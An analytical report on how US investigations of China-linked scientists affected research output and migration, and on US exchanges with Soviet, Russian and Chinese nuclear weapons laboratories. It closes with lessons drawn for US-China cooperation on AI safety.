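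The inquiries ended many more careers than the prosecutions did. Of 246 scientists named in the letters, 103 had lost their jobs four years later, most of them tenured, according to a Science article republished by the Institute of Human Virology. A university that depends on NIH grants takes a large financial risk if it defends one professor. Prosecution was also a threat, since the FBI had been involved in nearly a third of the inquiries by June 2020.

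*Pandora's Box* quotes a statement in which Monica Bertagnolli, a later NIH director, acknowledged that government actions against China had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers. She called this an unintended consequence and promised to work with universities to repair relations.

### Why the Justice Department ended the programme

Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the China Initiative in a speech on 23 February 2022. Olsen (2022) nonetheless said in *Countering Nation-State Threats* that China's government "stands apart" from other hostile states and that genuine security concerns had driven his department's work.

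He objected to grouping the cases under one country's name. This had helped create a perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China, and he thought the resulting distrust could damage security, because the Chinese government also targets Chinese Americans. He had also heard from scientists that the grant cases were discouraging legitimate research. From then on, his division would supervise such cases and consider whether a scientist had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered, and whether it was connected to national or economic security. A scientist who voluntarily corrected an old form would be less likely to face charges.

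The day after the speech, Thorp (2022), who edits the Science journals, argued in *The China Initiative must end* that the programme had found too little illegal activity to justify its cost, and very little evidence that trade secrets had reached China. His description fits most of the university cases but not the Justice Department's whole list, which includes several people convicted of stealing trade secrets for China. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative research institute, noted that Olsen's decision followed calls from left-leaning groups and a "drumbeat" of unfavourable press coverage.

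A year later, lawyers at Dechert found that the Justice Department was still pursuing espionage and trade secret theft but had dropped the China Initiative name and some of the more technical disclosure cases. The government could evidently stop much of what frightened scientists and still defend against espionage.

### How to measure the effect on scientists nobody charged

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses a difference-in-differences method. It compares the change in output after 2018 among American life scientists who had Chinese co-authors with the change among those whose foreign co-authors came from elsewhere. The second group is needed because many other things changed over the same period and could also have affected scientists' output.

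In data from Jia and colleagues, scientists with Chinese co-authors averaged 383.8 citations for each year's papers from 2015 to 2018, but only 147.4 for each year's papers from 2019 to 2021. Most of this fall occurred because newer papers have had less time to attract citations. In the comparison group, the average fell from 114.0 to 47.9, or 42 percent of its earlier level. If the average for scientists with Chinese co-authors had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 161. The actual average was roughly 9 percent lower. After the researchers adjusted for ethnicity and earlier productivity, the estimated loss was 10.5 percent.

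The method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the investigations. That is not obvious, because the scientists with Chinese partners had been much more successful to begin with. But Jia and colleagues found no sign that these scientists were already falling behind before 2018, and reweighting the comparison group to resemble them barely changed the estimate.

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to study researchers in China. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to American scientists' grants and choice of research topics. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) instead reports what scientists of Chinese descent at American universities said about their fears and plans.

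| Study | People exposed to the pressure | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 American life scientists with Chinese co-authors | 78,086 with co-authors only from other foreign countries | 2.1 percent fewer papers in the medical database PubMed; 10.5 percent fewer citations overall |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on American co-authors | 17,858 who relied on European co-authors | 6 percent fewer citations; about 9 percent fewer papers in top journals |
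| Li and colleagues | 6,926 American scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign co-authors | 17.5 percent less federal funding |
| Xie and colleagues | 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities | None | 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying again |

The investigated scientists were far too few to explain these losses. Jia and colleagues counted 214 in the NIH cases disclosed by July 2021, equal to less than 1 percent of their exposed group. Even if all 214 had stopped publishing, the group's average would have fallen by much less than 10 percent. Scientists at universities with publicly known investigations also did no worse than those elsewhere. Most of the damage was therefore probably to scientists whom nobody had accused.

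The reason for the lost citations is less clear. The scientists may have produced less useful work without their partners, or other researchers may have become reluctant to cite them. Jia and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

#### The pandemic and other changes

The pandemic is the most serious complication. China kept its borders nearly closed for almost three years, which could have hurt Americans with Chinese partners more than Americans with German ones, so comparing the two groups does not remove that effect. Jia and colleagues argue in response that the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money. The difference between fields is the stronger evidence, since one early year doesn't show much and many papers published in 2019 must have been under way before the first letters.

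China's pandemic border restrictions are less of a problem for Aghion and colleagues' study, because both groups they compared worked in China and had foreign partners. Differences between American and European restrictions could still have affected their result. The two studies have different weaknesses, so it is reassuring that they found losses of similar size.

Neither study can isolate the effect of the China Initiative, because the NIH had begun its inquiries three months earlier, and in 2018 Washington also tightened visas for some Chinese graduate students and started a trade war. Aghion and colleagues treat the new restrictions on research collaboration as a single shock. The figures are best understood as the effect of American pressure in general, and they do not show how much Olsen could have restored by ending one programme.

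The survey's likely biases exaggerate the harm, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. They conducted it for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and frightened scientists were probably more willing to answer. Anti-Asian hostility was also high during the pandemic. When scientists were asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent cited government investigations and 65 percent cited hate and violence against Asians.

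### Dropping a partner

Scientists can stop working with someone in China without otherwise changing their careers. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of researchers at leading American universities. Of those who had recently done research involving China, 16 percent had ended or suspended a collaboration early, most often to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative.

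After 2018, the chance that an exposed Chinese researcher would publish with a new or recent American co-author fell by 1.8 percentage points, from 24.5 percent, while the chance of publishing with a co-author of more than five years' standing rose by 1.5 points. Old contacts have also lasted among the experts who discuss AI safety, but that does little to help students who have not made any yet.

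The Chinese researchers found as many new co-authors as before, but the replacements had weaker publication records. The best researchers lost the most, perhaps because few people elsewhere could replace their American partners. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the loss was about four times what the Americans' share of authorship would predict. If an American was one of four authors on a paper, for example, her departure would reduce her Chinese partner's output by about a whole paper rather than a quarter of one.

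By a rough calculation, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the investigations, instead of 60,000. More Chinese than American researchers had partners in the other country, so China may have lost more in total. An American official who wanted to slow Chinese science could count this as a success. But the average loss per affected scientist was similar on both sides, China's output kept growing, and the research Americans lost was mostly medical or biological work with no obvious military use.

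The United States remained China's largest partner in technical research even after their joint work peaked in 2019, according to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an article by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

### Changing the subject

Other scientists moved to work less likely to attract attention. Chen, for example, went from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. To find less well-known cases, Li and colleagues compared the journals each scientist cited with those they had cited in earlier years. A physicist who suddenly cites mostly medical journals has probably changed subject. After 2018, the journals cited by American scientists with Chinese partners changed more than those cited by the comparison group.

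Changing subject seems to have protected some scientists' federal funding. Those who moved to new subjects did not differ significantly from the comparison group in federal funding, while those who kept their old subjects fell behind. But moving gave no such protection to scientists of Asian descent, early-career scientists, or those in the most sensitive fields. The scientists who moved may also have already been better at winning grants, though many moved before they received any new money. Li and colleagues disclose that China's National Natural Science Foundation funded the research.

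By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the scientists with Chinese partners were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the others. Those who stopped were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing, so this result should worry AI researchers more than the figures for medicine. But many AI safety researchers work for companies or privately funded institutes and do not depend on federal grants.

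When researchers change subject, the loss to safety research is easy to overlook. A computer scientist who gives up a joint project on whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks and studies medical images instead may publish as many papers as before.

*Does Chinese research hinge on US co-authors?* (2023), an earlier version of the study by Aghion and colleagues, found that Chinese researchers with American partners had also changed direction, moving towards more basic research.

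### Leaving the country

Many more scientists considered leaving the United States than left. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 61 percent had considered it, though 89 percent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Junior faculty and people with federal grants were especially likely to have considered leaving.

Researchers can detect a scientist's move to China when the address on their papers changes from an American university to a Chinese one. Xie and colleagues found that the number returning to China each year was already three to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018, and five to six times that level in most fields by 2021. China's growing research budgets and generous job offers had therefore been attracting people long before the investigations, which probably sped up an existing trend. Jia and colleagues found suggestive evidence that life scientists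 with Chinese partners became more likely to leave after 2018, but too few moved to have much effect on publication figures.

A few departures can still matter. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a centre for computer vision and learning at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced his return to China in 2019 and later led Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Students who never come to the United States are harder to count than scientists who leave. A University of Pennsylvania study, described by R&D World, found that fewer Chinese scientists were studying and staying in the country.

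### Attempts to bring the restrictions back

Some members of Congress want to revive the China Initiative. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar programme called the CCP Initiative, after the Chinese Communist Party, but the bill did not become law. Its supporters tried again in 2025. That summer the House Appropriations Committee also told the Justice Department to re-establish the original programme, but Congress left the instruction out of its final spending agreement in January 2026.

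The SAFE Research Act, a bill proposed by John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China, would have affected many more scientists. It would have denied federal money to researchers who had worked in the previous five years with people at institutions linked to China or other adversaries. The House added it to its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, and Science called it a "sweeping ban on Chinese collaborations" in a headline. Congress removed it from the final bill that December. Neither the ban nor a new China Initiative seems to have become law since, although supporters can attach either one to a later bill.

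Federal agencies can restrict research without an act of Congress. In May 2025 the NIH stopped approving new grants that pass money to foreign partners until it had a better way to track the funds. The restriction applied to partners in all countries, not just China.

Supporters of a funding ban reasonably object to American taxpayers paying for work that strengthens China's military. A ban on future projects with named military laboratories would address this. A ban that also covered the previous five years would punish people for collaborations that were lawful and fully disclosed at the time. An American who wrote a paper on AI safeguards with a colleague at a covered Chinese university in 2024 could lose federal funding until 2029. Unlike a scientist who had left a grant off a form, she would have no omission to correct.

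## Exchanges between rival nuclear laboratories, 1986–2014

The scientists affected by the China Initiative mostly worked at universities, on subjects such as medicine and engineering. Governments have much more reason to keep nuclear weapons scientists apart, yet American weapons scientists worked with Russian ones from 1992 to 2014. An American environmental group had helped prepare the way in 1986 by putting seismometers near a Soviet test site. A similar exchange with China lasted about five years and ended amid accusations of spying.

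### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

American presidents from Eisenhower to Carter wanted a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. The main obstacle was verification, because a country might secretly test underground. Ronald Reagan opposed a ban. But Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, stopped Soviet tests in July 1985 and said that verification would not prevent a treaty.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental non-profit, took up the offer on 22 May 1986 by proposing joint monitoring stations near each country's main test site. The Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement six days later. Cochran, who negotiated for NRDC, writes in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that the group raised about $1 million in three weeks. American and Soviet seismologists set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July. That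 day, in a decision titled *On building seismic stations* (1986), the Soviet leadership told its diplomats to inform Washington that it supported the work.

By the end of August there were three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. The teams began with mostly borrowed seismometers on the surface. They later put better ones in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where there is less noise. The equipment for this second phase cost more than $600,000.

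When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the government insisted that the stations stay off during each test. A military official flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments, then came back to let the teams restart them. At first the stations were off about half the time, partly because of travel delays. The shutdowns did limited damage to the project because NRDC wanted to show that instruments could detect secret tests, and Soviet officials were now telling it about theirs in advance.

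The stations recorded American tests in Nevada, earthquakes, industrial explosions and background noise. The noise determines how small an explosion a station can detect, and the earthquakes and known explosions show how well different seismic waves travel through the region. In September 1987 the teams also set off three large chemical explosions.

Opponents of a ban argued that the Soviet Union could hide small tests by exploding bombs inside large underground cavities, which muffle the shock. Charles Archambeau, who directed the project's seismic research, had calculated with two colleagues that 40 stations, 25 of them on Soviet territory, could still verify a limit of one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). They assumed that the Soviet Union had quiet enough sites and that high-frequency waves travelled well through its rock. Early recordings from Kazakhstan were consistent with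 both assumptions. But Archambeau was testing his own theory, so sceptics had reason to want an independent check.

Opponents also claimed that the Soviet Union had already cheated on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, the energy it releases, from the size of the waves that reach distant instruments. The rock deep below Kazakhstan absorbs less of these waves than the rock below Nevada, so an explosion of the same yield looks bigger there.

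Suppose, using invented figures, that a Nevada test of Y kilotons has a magnitude of 4 + 0.75 × log₁₀Y. A 150-kiloton test then measures 5.63. If the same explosion in Kazakhstan measures 5.93, an analyst who applies the Nevada formula will estimate about 380 kilotons and wrongly accuse the Soviet Union of breaking a treaty.

The stations made it possible to measure this error, because a wave weakens by the same amount in either direction between Nevada and Kazakhstan, and the American government knew the yields of its own tests. Cochran said that the early data, like other recent analyses, were consistent with Soviet compliance. The results were preliminary, however, and his organisation wanted a test ban. The findings also could not persuade anyone who wanted to keep testing for reasons unrelated to compliance.

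The American half of the project went badly. When NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to choose sites around the Nevada Test Site in September 1986, the Reagan administration said they could visit only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the administration's preferred method of measuring yields. The Soviet side refused. The seismologists got seven days in the United States and, while in California, chose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples.

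The administration had a better technical case than Cochran acknowledged. CORRTEX measures the speed of the shock wave within a few tens of metres of the bomb, which is more direct than measuring seismic waves from another continent. It worked for tests of 75 to 150 kilotons, close to the treaty's limit. But inspectors need access to the test and reliable information about the surrounding rock, and the method works poorly on small explosions. It was therefore much more useful for checking the existing limit than for verifying a complete ban.

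In December 1987 the two governments agreed to test CORRTEX together, after Moscow dropped its political objections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The next year each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping later arms control agreements, and the Senate approved the 1974 treaty in 1990. NRDC was not solely responsible for this progress, but it had shown that the Soviet Union would let American instruments in.

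### The Russian laboratories

After the Nevada half of the experiment, Siegfried Hecker went to a steakhouse with Soviet scientists. Hecker was the director of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. In an interview with the laboratory, he recalled that one of the Soviet scientists wanted to do science together next rather than more verification.

In 1990 Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, invited American weapons scientists to the secret cities where his colleagues worked. *Doomed to Cooperate*, a Physics Today review of Hecker's book, recounts that Hecker struggled to get permission for an exchange until December 1991, when Energy Secretary James Watkins agreed. The Soviet Union collapsed weeks later. In February 1992 the directors of the main American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other.

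By then the new danger was that a guard or engineer might steal nuclear material or sell what he knew. In his 2017 talk *Doomed to Cooperate*, Hecker put the former Soviet stockpile at tens of thousands of weapons and more than a million kilograms of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. The nuclear complex employed hundreds of thousands of people and was desperately short of money.

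The scientists began with joint experiments and moved on to securing nuclear material with physical barriers, access controls and accurate accounts. The accounts matter because a thief may be an employee. An employee who takes 50 grams of plutonium from each of 20 containers has stolen a kilogram without removing a container, so counting the containers would not reveal the theft. Measuring the radiation from each one could.

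The work had strong political support in Washington. In 1991 Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, under a law written by the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar. The Energy Department, which owns the American laboratories, ran the laboratory exchange separately from the Pentagon's program.

Hecker's *Epilogue* to *Doomed to Cooperate*, the 2016 book he edited, reports that despite widespread fears, Russia had no serious nuclear accident in its weapons complex, lost very little nuclear material and had no weapons stolen. This is a good record, but it is unclear how much of it was due to the programme, since Russian officials also wanted to keep their weapons secure. Some thefts may also have gone undetected. Hecker, who helped run the programme, does not weigh these results against its cost.

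American help with securing and accounting for Russia's nuclear materials was probably worth the risk. Hecker considers the 1990s the most dangerous period in the history of Russia's nuclear complex, and a stolen bomb could have ended up abroad. Some Americans later asked whether they should have left Russia to deal with its decaying complex alone. The question was reasonable, since Russia kept its arsenal and, as Hecker acknowledges, adopted a more aggressive nuclear doctrine.

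By the 2000s, Russia had lost interest in American help at its own sites but welcomed joint science and nuclear energy projects, while the United States mainly wanted to continue the security work. Each government saw doing the work the other preferred as a favour. Two decades of friendship among the scientists did not protect the exchanges after the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014. Both governments refused to authorise meetings between their weapons scientists or let them attend each other's conferences, and in December Russia told the Americans that it would end most of the remaining security work.

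### The Chinese laboratories and the Cox Report

American and Chinese weapons scientists met before their governments had an exchange programme. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, gives much of the credit to Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University who visited Los Alamos in 1978. Yang later arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, to see China's test site at Lop Nur. Agnew brought home rock samples, which interested American seismologists for the same reason that the ground in Kazakhstan did. Five more Americans went in 1990, three of whom worked in intelligence analysis. Both countries were collecting information about each other's weapons. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what such visitors learned about the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese tests.

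Hecker went to China in 1994 to find out whether its nuclear material was as badly protected as Russia's. He found lax security at one civilian institute. He and his colleagues also concluded that a Chinese weapon might produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive detonated by accident, because its designers had apparently not ruled this out. Chinese scientists wanted to discuss weapon safety, so the two sides had a shared interest.

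*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) dates the official exchange to a State Department request of July 1994. Officials from six American agencies supervised it and limited it to preventing proliferation and protecting nuclear material. The Americans consequently lost much of their contact with the weapons scientists Hecker had met. Chinese trust was also limited. China tested a warhead design that October while Hecker was visiting its main weapons laboratory, and he did not know about it at the time.

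Joint projects began in 1997. The most important, and one of the last, was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where the partners showed Chinese officials how to combine different technologies to protect nuclear material.

That year the House of Representatives set up a committee under Republican Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. In October the committee turned to the weapons laboratories. An informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead. On 25 May 1999 the committee reported publicly that China had stolen secrets about the W88 and six other warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. It also alleged that visits by Chinese weapons scientists helped Beijing find Americans to target.

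By then the government had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos whom the FBI suspected of spying. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but they held him in solitary confinement for copying restricted files. He was released when he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker does not defend the prosecution, but he still considers Lee's security violations egregious.

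A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah gave a more careful account in April 1999. It confirmed that China had obtained classified information by spying and had probably sped up its weapons development as a result, but thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel also wanted a separate study of the laboratory contacts, and thought those contacts could benefit safety and arms control.

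Other specialists attacked the Cox Report more directly. *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions. Di Capua insisted in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* that the exchange had operated under elaborate controls from the start. Neither Panofsky nor Di Capua was neutral, because Panofsky had worked with Chinese physicists since the 1970s and Di Capua came from one of the weapons laboratories. However, the dates support them on one point. The informant produced his evidence in 1995, two years before the first joint project, so the information cannot have leaked through the joint projects. It could have leaked during earlier visits, although nobody has proved that it did.

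The argument had little effect on the exchange, which ended when American officials discouraged further contact and the Chinese government broke off relations with the laboratories. In 2004 Chinese weapons scientists told Hecker that they wanted to resume, but General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw them, required a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in George W. Bush's administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian insisted on both, partly because the Chinese public had believed the Cox Report too and suspected the country's weapons pioneers of copying their life's work.

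The laboratory exchange was still sensitive 15 years after the Cox Report, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Work with Chinese civilian institutes recovered sooner. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Official cooperation has since broken down again, but experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that helped organise the meeting.

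### Why the Russian exchange lasted longer

| | United States and Russia | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interest | Both wanted to prevent theft from a complex in financial crisis | Americans wanted safer weapons and material; Chinese weapons scientists mainly wanted basic science |
| Official sponsorship | Energy Department approval from 1991 | State Department approval from 1994, with six agencies supervising |
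| Personal trust | Two decades of visits and joint experiments | Friendly visits, but little joint work with weapons scientists |
| Standing in Congress | Early support from both parties for securing Soviet weapons | No comparable law, then the Cox investigation |

A spy scandal alone did not necessarily end an exchange. The FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, in February 1994, and Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents, in 2001, but the Russian exchange survived both scandals. Neither man worked at a nuclear laboratory, which made the exchange easier to protect. Members of Congress also feared what would happen to Russia's weapons if they stopped paying for security there, so they had a reason to continue even if Russia was spying. China's nuclear complex was poor and isolated but not collapsing, so an American politician could oppose the exchange with China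 without seeming to risk a catastrophe.

The Americans also had more to lose to China, which had conducted about 45 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. Only around 100 of the 20,000 people at China's main weapons organisation worked on securing nuclear material or related subjects, and its leaders told Hecker they were much more interested in fundamental science.

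Hecker argues that China mainly wanted to learn how Americans organise research, and was much less interested in particular secrets. He is answering people who think China built its arsenal by theft, but his argument may worry them more than it reassures them, since he also says that this kind of knowledge "could last forever" and that China later modelled its weapons laboratories on American ones. But Chinese scientists could learn much of it at American universities, so ending a small exchange about locks and inventories did little to keep it from them. They were also working with Russian weapons laboratories by 1993, and in 2020 the head of the Chinese organisation was still writing to the Russians about their continuing cooperation.

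### Did experts shape policy?

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, sets out a theory of how experts like these influence governments. He calls a network of experts an epistemic community if its members have recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. They also share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Haas expected these communities to matter most when leaders are uncertain and need someone to explain a problem. The experts can then frame the choices, propose policies and build their ideas into institutions.

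The seismologists of 1986 shared standards of evidence but not necessarily a policy goal. One of the Americans told the Los Angeles Times (*2 UCSD Scientists Will Check Soviet Nuclear Tests*) that he wanted to distance himself from NRDC's politics and suspected that Soviet motives were not purely scientific. He went anyway because the data would be valuable. This fits a looser version of the theory. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) found that the American arms control community was made up of several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals.

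Haas's theory fits the Russian exchange best. The Soviet collapse left leaders facing a danger they did not understand. The scientists knew the sites, the materials and each other, and they helped turn a general fear of stolen bombs into practical work.

The theory explains the China case less well. Hecker, the Jeremiah panel and the Stanford critics had plenty of expertise, but Congress mostly ignored them, perhaps because it was listening to different experts. Notra Trulock, the Energy Department's head of counterintelligence, became a star witness for the Cox Committee and also claimed authoritative knowledge. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) argues that researchers have applied the concept too narrowly to scientists. A study limited to the physicists would not explain why they lost the argument in Congress.

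Experts may succeed mainly when leaders already want what they propose. Gorbachev wanted a test ban before NRDC arrived, and Reagan still opposed one after the recordings came in. Three cases are too few to separate the influence of experts from the wishes of the governments that let them work.

### What AI researchers take from the nuclear cases

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) takes as a precedent permissive action links, devices designed to prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, which the United States described to the Soviet Union in the 1960s. RAND thinks earlier contact between experts made this possible and that the lack of it impeded similar help to China and Pakistan. It concludes that Americans should get to know Chinese AI specialists now. Hecker's history suggests that contact may not be enough. After visiting Lop Nur, Agnew took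 a Chinese request for the devices to Washington, but Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade sharing them.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Jeffrey Ding compared how the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that more complex safety technologies require closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Anyone who wanted to share "permissive action links for AI", an idea Ding discusses, would therefore need to know whether an engineer could explain them without revealing much about the model.

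AI researchers disagree about how easily safety can be separated from capability. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats them as two streams of research, so that countries could coordinate on safety while restricting work on capabilities. RAND is less optimistic, pointing out that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips. Even a pure safety measure can encourage risk. American officials refused to give Pakistan permissive action links partly because they feared that better control would lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness, and RAND worries that militaries could similarly put a more reliable AI system to more dangerous uses. RAND's examples are convincing enough that the separation should be checked for each method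 rather than assumed.

The other large difference is that governments owned the nuclear laboratories, whereas many AI laboratories are private companies. Hecker needed a cabinet secretary's permission to start the exchanges. Bucknall and colleagues note that companies can have their own reasons to cooperate across borders, such as access to a market or compatible products, and commercial AI laboratories are often willing to publish safety research. They can therefore share some methods without waiting for a summit, but a government that wants a joint test has to persuade companies that compete with each other.

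Hecker told Washington in 1994 that scientific research was always the best place to start, because it builds trust for more sensitive work. RAND considers technical research the riskier part of AI and would instead begin with subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, where it thinks Americans could learn from Chinese experience. RAND's approach seems better suited to AI, where a lead of a few months may matter and joint research could shorten it. But officials who exchange incident reports may never get to know each other as well as scientists who have run an experiment together.
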